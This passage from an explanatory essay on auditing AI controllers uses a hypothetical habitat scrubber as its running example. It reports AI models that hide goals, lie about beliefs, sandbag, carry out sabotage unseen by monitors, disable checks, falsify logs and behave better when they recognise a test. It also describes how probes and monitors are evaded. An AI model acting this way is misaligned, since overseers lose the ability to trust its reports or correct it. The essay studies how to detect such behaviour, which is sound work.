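| White-box | All weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain a copy | Its worst inputs, proofs about small networks, signs of what it represents internally |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, logs, internal test results | Whether its training included worn scrubbers or rewarded reassuring reports |

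One failed black-box test proves that a controller has a fault, but without further assumptions, no number of passed tests can prove that it has none. White-box access makes the search for faults much more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which small change in the input would push the output furthest towards "scrubber off".

It can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the crew suspect that an agent reports lower carbon dioxide levels to managers than to engineers. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect examples. If the agent's internal activity contained no information about who was asking, it could not treat the two groups differently. (An auditor who looks for this information and fails to find it has weaker evidence, since the search may have missed it.)

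Owners resist white-box access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers, without being able to copy the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as the necessary minimum. They work on any model, expose fewer secrets, and give concrete evidence about the system itself, whereas training records describe only how developers built it. The paper also claims that audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This seems too strong, because the owner might tamper with the answers, or the controller might recognise the test.

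Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated an owner who tampers with the answers an auditor receives. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and sometimes replaced a classifier's answer to the auditor's query with its answer to a different input. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Auditors who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the classifier's raw score and internal layers raised the average AUROC to roughly 0.7.

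Access mattered much less when the auditor wanted to measure the average difference in how a classifier treated two groups. More queries and computing power helped more than access did, because the auditor could calculate the difference from the outputs. Working from outside, an auditor could similarly measure how often the cabin's controller runs its scrubber, but would have trouble establishing that the answers came from the installed program.

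In practice, a system's owner decides how much access outside auditors get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to the leading AI systems is at the developer's discretion and is often black-box only. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

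### Does certification require understanding?

People sometimes argue that what nobody can understand, nobody can certify. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. To certify a controller, an authority needs good grounds for expecting it to keep people safe in a stated use.
2. Nobody can have such grounds without understanding how the controller reaches its decisions.
3. Nobody understands how this controller reaches its decisions.

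The first premise is reasonable, though an authority normally certifies a whole system, including its monitors and backups. The third is a matter of degree. A verifier proved that the vancomycin network never prescribes a dose above the limit, without anyone needing to know what its 192 hidden units do. People can therefore understand one property of a network well enough without understanding the rest.

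The second premise is the weak one, because external limits on a controller's behavior can replace an understanding of its workings, as the fixed code around the cabin's scrubber does. A more familiar but less convincing reply is that authorities license pilots without understanding their brains. Pilots resemble one another, and aviation has a century of experience of how they fail, but a new model may fail in ways that no earlier one did.

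An outside bound is not enough when the harm can bypass it. Suppose there has been a fire in the next module and the crew ask the agent whether they can open the hatch. The code that limits the scrubber can't prevent the harm from a wrong "yes". Only a measurement from the other side of the hatch would help, and if the crew have one, they don't need to ask the agent. A bound is also hard to set where every action is dangerous in some state, as with insulin dosing, because the monitor then has to estimate the patient's state at least as well as the controller does.

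The argument is still fairly strong in such cases, but it supports only a narrower conclusion. An authority could reasonably certify an agent to run the scrubber but not to advise on hatches.

### What Rice's theorem implies

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. "Always outputs 'scrubber on' for readings of 2.5 or more" is a property of this kind, so no algorithm can check it for every possible controller, though it can still be possible to verify a particular one.

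The theorem that no single method can verify all programs, including those that may never stop, does not rule out verifying a fixed, finite network. A trained network performs a set number of operations and stops, and its inputs have a limited number of digits, so an auditor could in principle try them all. A 16-bit carbon dioxide reading has 65,536 possible values, which a computer can check in under a second. A network with five such inputs has 2⁸⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, and checking a billion a second would take 38 million years. Because checking every combination can take this long, verifiers use bounds that cover many inputs at once.

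An agent that keeps notes and calls tools in a loop is closer to the programs in the theorem, because its memory has no fixed size. Capping its memory and running time makes the question decidable again, but there may still be far too many possible histories to check.

Rice's theorem also covers only what a program computes, not how. It therefore doesn't address whether a network internally represents the true carbon dioxide level.

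A more serious limit is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some kinds of hidden behaviour that no practical test will detect.

### When a controller knows more than it reports

Suppose an agent reads the carbon dioxide sensor on the wall, the fan's power meter and a camera. The sensor shows 2.3 mmHg because a vent is blowing clean air at it, but the crew are breathing 4.2 mmHg. The agent's internal activity may well track the true level, since the camera shows the vent and the agent needs that level to predict how long the absorbent will last. Yet the agent reports 2.3 mmHg when the crew ask for the level.

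In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues gave the name *eliciting latent knowledge* to the task of getting the 4.2 out of such a model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their distinction between two ways a model might answer. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see.

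Ordinary training can't reliably produce the translator. The crew can reward correct answers only when they know them, and in those cases the translator and the simulator give the same answers. Their answers differ when the sensor has fooled the crew, but then the crew would mark the true answer, 4.2, as a mistake. Every such case in the training data pushes the model towards the simulator.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns part of this problem into a test with four datasets. In *measurement tampering*, an AI manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where all the measurements may indicate success even though the outcome was a failure. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones in the untrusted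 part without seeing the true outcomes.

In one dataset, a short program starts with a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" then act, and three checks test for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. In one fake success, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector's code makes the shine and name checks pass.

The most interesting technique uses disagreement between checks, which probably means that something has interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise those cases, then used it to look for the same signs where all the checks agreed. An auditor in the cabin could learn what interference looks like inside the controller from cases where one of three sensors was wrong, then search for it when all three agree.

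This technique did best on a dataset of stories about an AI that may cheat its auditors, but it was far from perfect. On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to matching a probe trained on the true answers. No technique worked very well on a dataset about whether code was correct. The scores are now mostly of historical interest because the models were tiny by today's standards and the researchers created the tampering themselves.

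Later work on mechanistic anomaly detection looks more generally for outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process. EleutherAI, a research group, trained "quirky" models that answered accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and followed an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that detectors could distinguish the two kinds of behaviour well on only some tasks. When EleutherAI switched to a different base model, detection became much worse on non-arithmetic tasks, and the group called its results discouraging.

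*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that slightly changes a network's weights many times and checks whether the network's error on a new case rises and falls with its error on trusted cases. If it doesn't, a different mechanism probably produced the output. In language models, the method detected several kinds of planted trigger with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when the model had been trained to disguise its internal activity. A planted trigger may be easier to detect than a habit the model picked up in ordinary training, and the main tests did not include a tampered sensor.

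*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites AI agents that have already disabled checks or falsified intermediate results, and warns that agents able to modify their own software can carry such tampering forward from one version to the next.

### Reading beliefs with probes

Auditors would most like a lie detector, and the two main recent studies of probes for this purpose reach rather different conclusions.

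In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute began with a weakness in earlier tests. A model trained to say false things may believe them, in which case it isn't lying. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the beliefs they were hiding. One model assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine grammar when translating her words into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked.

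Three detectors that relied on internal activity or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when researchers prompted ordinary models to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On the specially trained models, the same detectors scored 0.50 to 0.65. A language model that read those models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also rechecked an influential earlier probe, which had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. After they corrected how its threshold was set, it caught 73%.

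Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results from larger probes trained on 163,016 transcripts. In the most striking test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal. The denial was true of one model and false of the other, so the text alone could not distinguish them, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. Scores were above 0.9 on five of the eight models with hidden goals. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared its probabilities of saying "yes" and "no". This method did about as well as the probe, so grey-box access may be enough for some of this work.

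A probe with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In the test with the two denials, the probe caught 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 3% of honest answers. If the cabin's controller reported every 15 minutes, the same rates would produce about 1,050 false alarms a year. If one report in 10,000 were a lie, the probe would catch most of the three or four lies a year, but only about one alarm in 300 would be genuine.

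Probes also tend to fail on unfamiliar lies. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the type of lie used in training to 0.67 on new types. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe that is nearly perfect in one setting can do worse than chance in another. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), one reason is that simple probes may confuse lying with negation. Such a probe might flag "the scrubber is not running" as a lie because of the word "not".

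A model may also hold a belief in only some situations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to behave normally with free users. The model denied the hidden goal when free users asked about it, and the probe flagged almost none of these denials. The researchers suggest that the model did not "believe" it had the goal when talking to free users. An auditor who questions a controller only during normal operation could miss a goal that becomes active in an emergency.

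*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) shows that a model trained to evade a probe can defeat it. The researchers had earlier reported a way to get accurate readings despite the evasion, but retracted the claim. A developer who rewards a model for passing a probe may therefore be training it to evade detection. For now, an alarm from a probe is a good reason to check the air, but the absence of one doesn't justify certifying the controller.

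### Asking the controller to explain itself

Auditors can also ask the controller what happened, but its answers have limited value. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. All 19 models registered the change internally, as shown by their greater surprise at the text that followed, but almost none could say what had happened. When a model mentioned something odd, it invented an innocent cause, such as a typo.

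*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mention unprompted that a conversation has been edited in under 1% of cases, even if they can identify the editing when asked. If an agent reads a doctored maintenance log and doesn't comment, the crew have learned nothing about whether the log is genuine, so they should at least ask the agent whether it has been altered.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what it relied on. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Similarly, an agent might copy yesterday's carbon dioxide level while its reasoning describes carefully checking today's.

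Written reasoning has still helped people catch misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called monitoring it valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra suggests this concern was justified. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability across most lengths of output.

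These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But fewer flags are reassuring only if the monitor can still detect misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

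### Controllers that recognise a test

A controller may behave well because it has recognised a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reported that the share of tests in which a model's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they believe they are being tested.

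The effect on an audit depends on how often the agent recognises a test. Suppose an agent gives false reports 5% of the time in normal use and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the auditor measures a rate of 4%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 95% of them, the auditor measures 0.25%, a twentieth of the true rate. The published figure counts only cases where the model wrote that it suspected a test, so the true share may be higher, and it will become harder to estimate as models reveal less in their reasoning.

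Auditors can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying sensor data from real missions. They can also examine what the controller did in ordinary service, when there was no test for it to detect.

### Checking logs against physical records

An audit of conduct compares what a controller reported with what it did, so auditors don't need to understand the underlying model. *AgentDecept* (2026) does this for 477 scenarios that put agents under pressure, for example through orders from a superior or corrupted files. Researchers recorded every observation, action and report, which let them identify agents that claimed to have finished after an action had failed or left out limitations they knew about. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checks recorded successes against saved logs and repeated runs, so it can catch an agent that did the task but misreported how.

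Both depend on an honest log. Engineers can make a log *tamper-evident* by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If someone changes Tuesday's entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. A controller with write access could recalculate the whole chain, so the crew should copy the latest fingerprint onto paper each evening or send it to Earth. They can then detect any later change to the entries that fingerprint covers.

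A hash chain protects the log only from changes made after an entry is written. If the controller writes "scrubber on" while the scrubber's fan is stopped, the chain preserves the false entry. Auditors therefore have to compare the log with physical records that the controller can't write to.

The crew's breathing raises the cabin's carbon dioxide level by 24 × 0.7 = 16.8 mmHg a day, so the scrubber has to run for 16.8 / 1.5 = 11.2 hours a day to keep the level steady. Suppose Tuesday's log records 11.2 hours, but the fan's power meter shows only nine. In nine hours the scrubber can remove at most 13.5 mmHg, so if the meter is right, the level rose by at least 3.3 mmHg and was above 5 by midnight. A handheld reading from Tuesday night would show whether it was. Without one, the auditor can check Wednesday's power record, which should show about 2.2 extra hours if the scrubber brought the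 level back down. A forger would have to make all of these records consistent, including the ones on paper.

If the scrubber stores the gas it removes, the auditor can rule out spent absorbent by weighing the storage tank, which should gain about 4 kg a day. Neither record reveals a steady sensor offset, so the auditor also needs dated readings from a tested meter.

Records that match too closely can also be a sign of tampering. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes how arms inspectors can check whether someone has altered the software in a radiation detector. They run the detector through the same random series of settings before and after the suspected tampering and compare the results. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets of results should differ by a predictable amount. A much larger difference suggests that something has changed, and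 a much smaller one is also suspicious. If carbon dioxide readings from two different days in the cabin match to the last digit, someone has probably replayed a recording.

A later version, *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026), compares the suspect detector with a trusted copy. In a trial with three detectors, the method revealed a representative tampering attempt, but it can't distinguish tampering from accidental damage. A habitat could keep a sealed spare sensor as the trusted copy.

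Auditors who compare records by hand will probably have to sample them. If they check one day in ten at random, a controller that falsifies its log on 20 days a year has about a 12% chance of escaping notice, but one that falsifies it on a single day has a 90% chance. A simple program on a separate computer could compare the scrubber log with the power meter every day.
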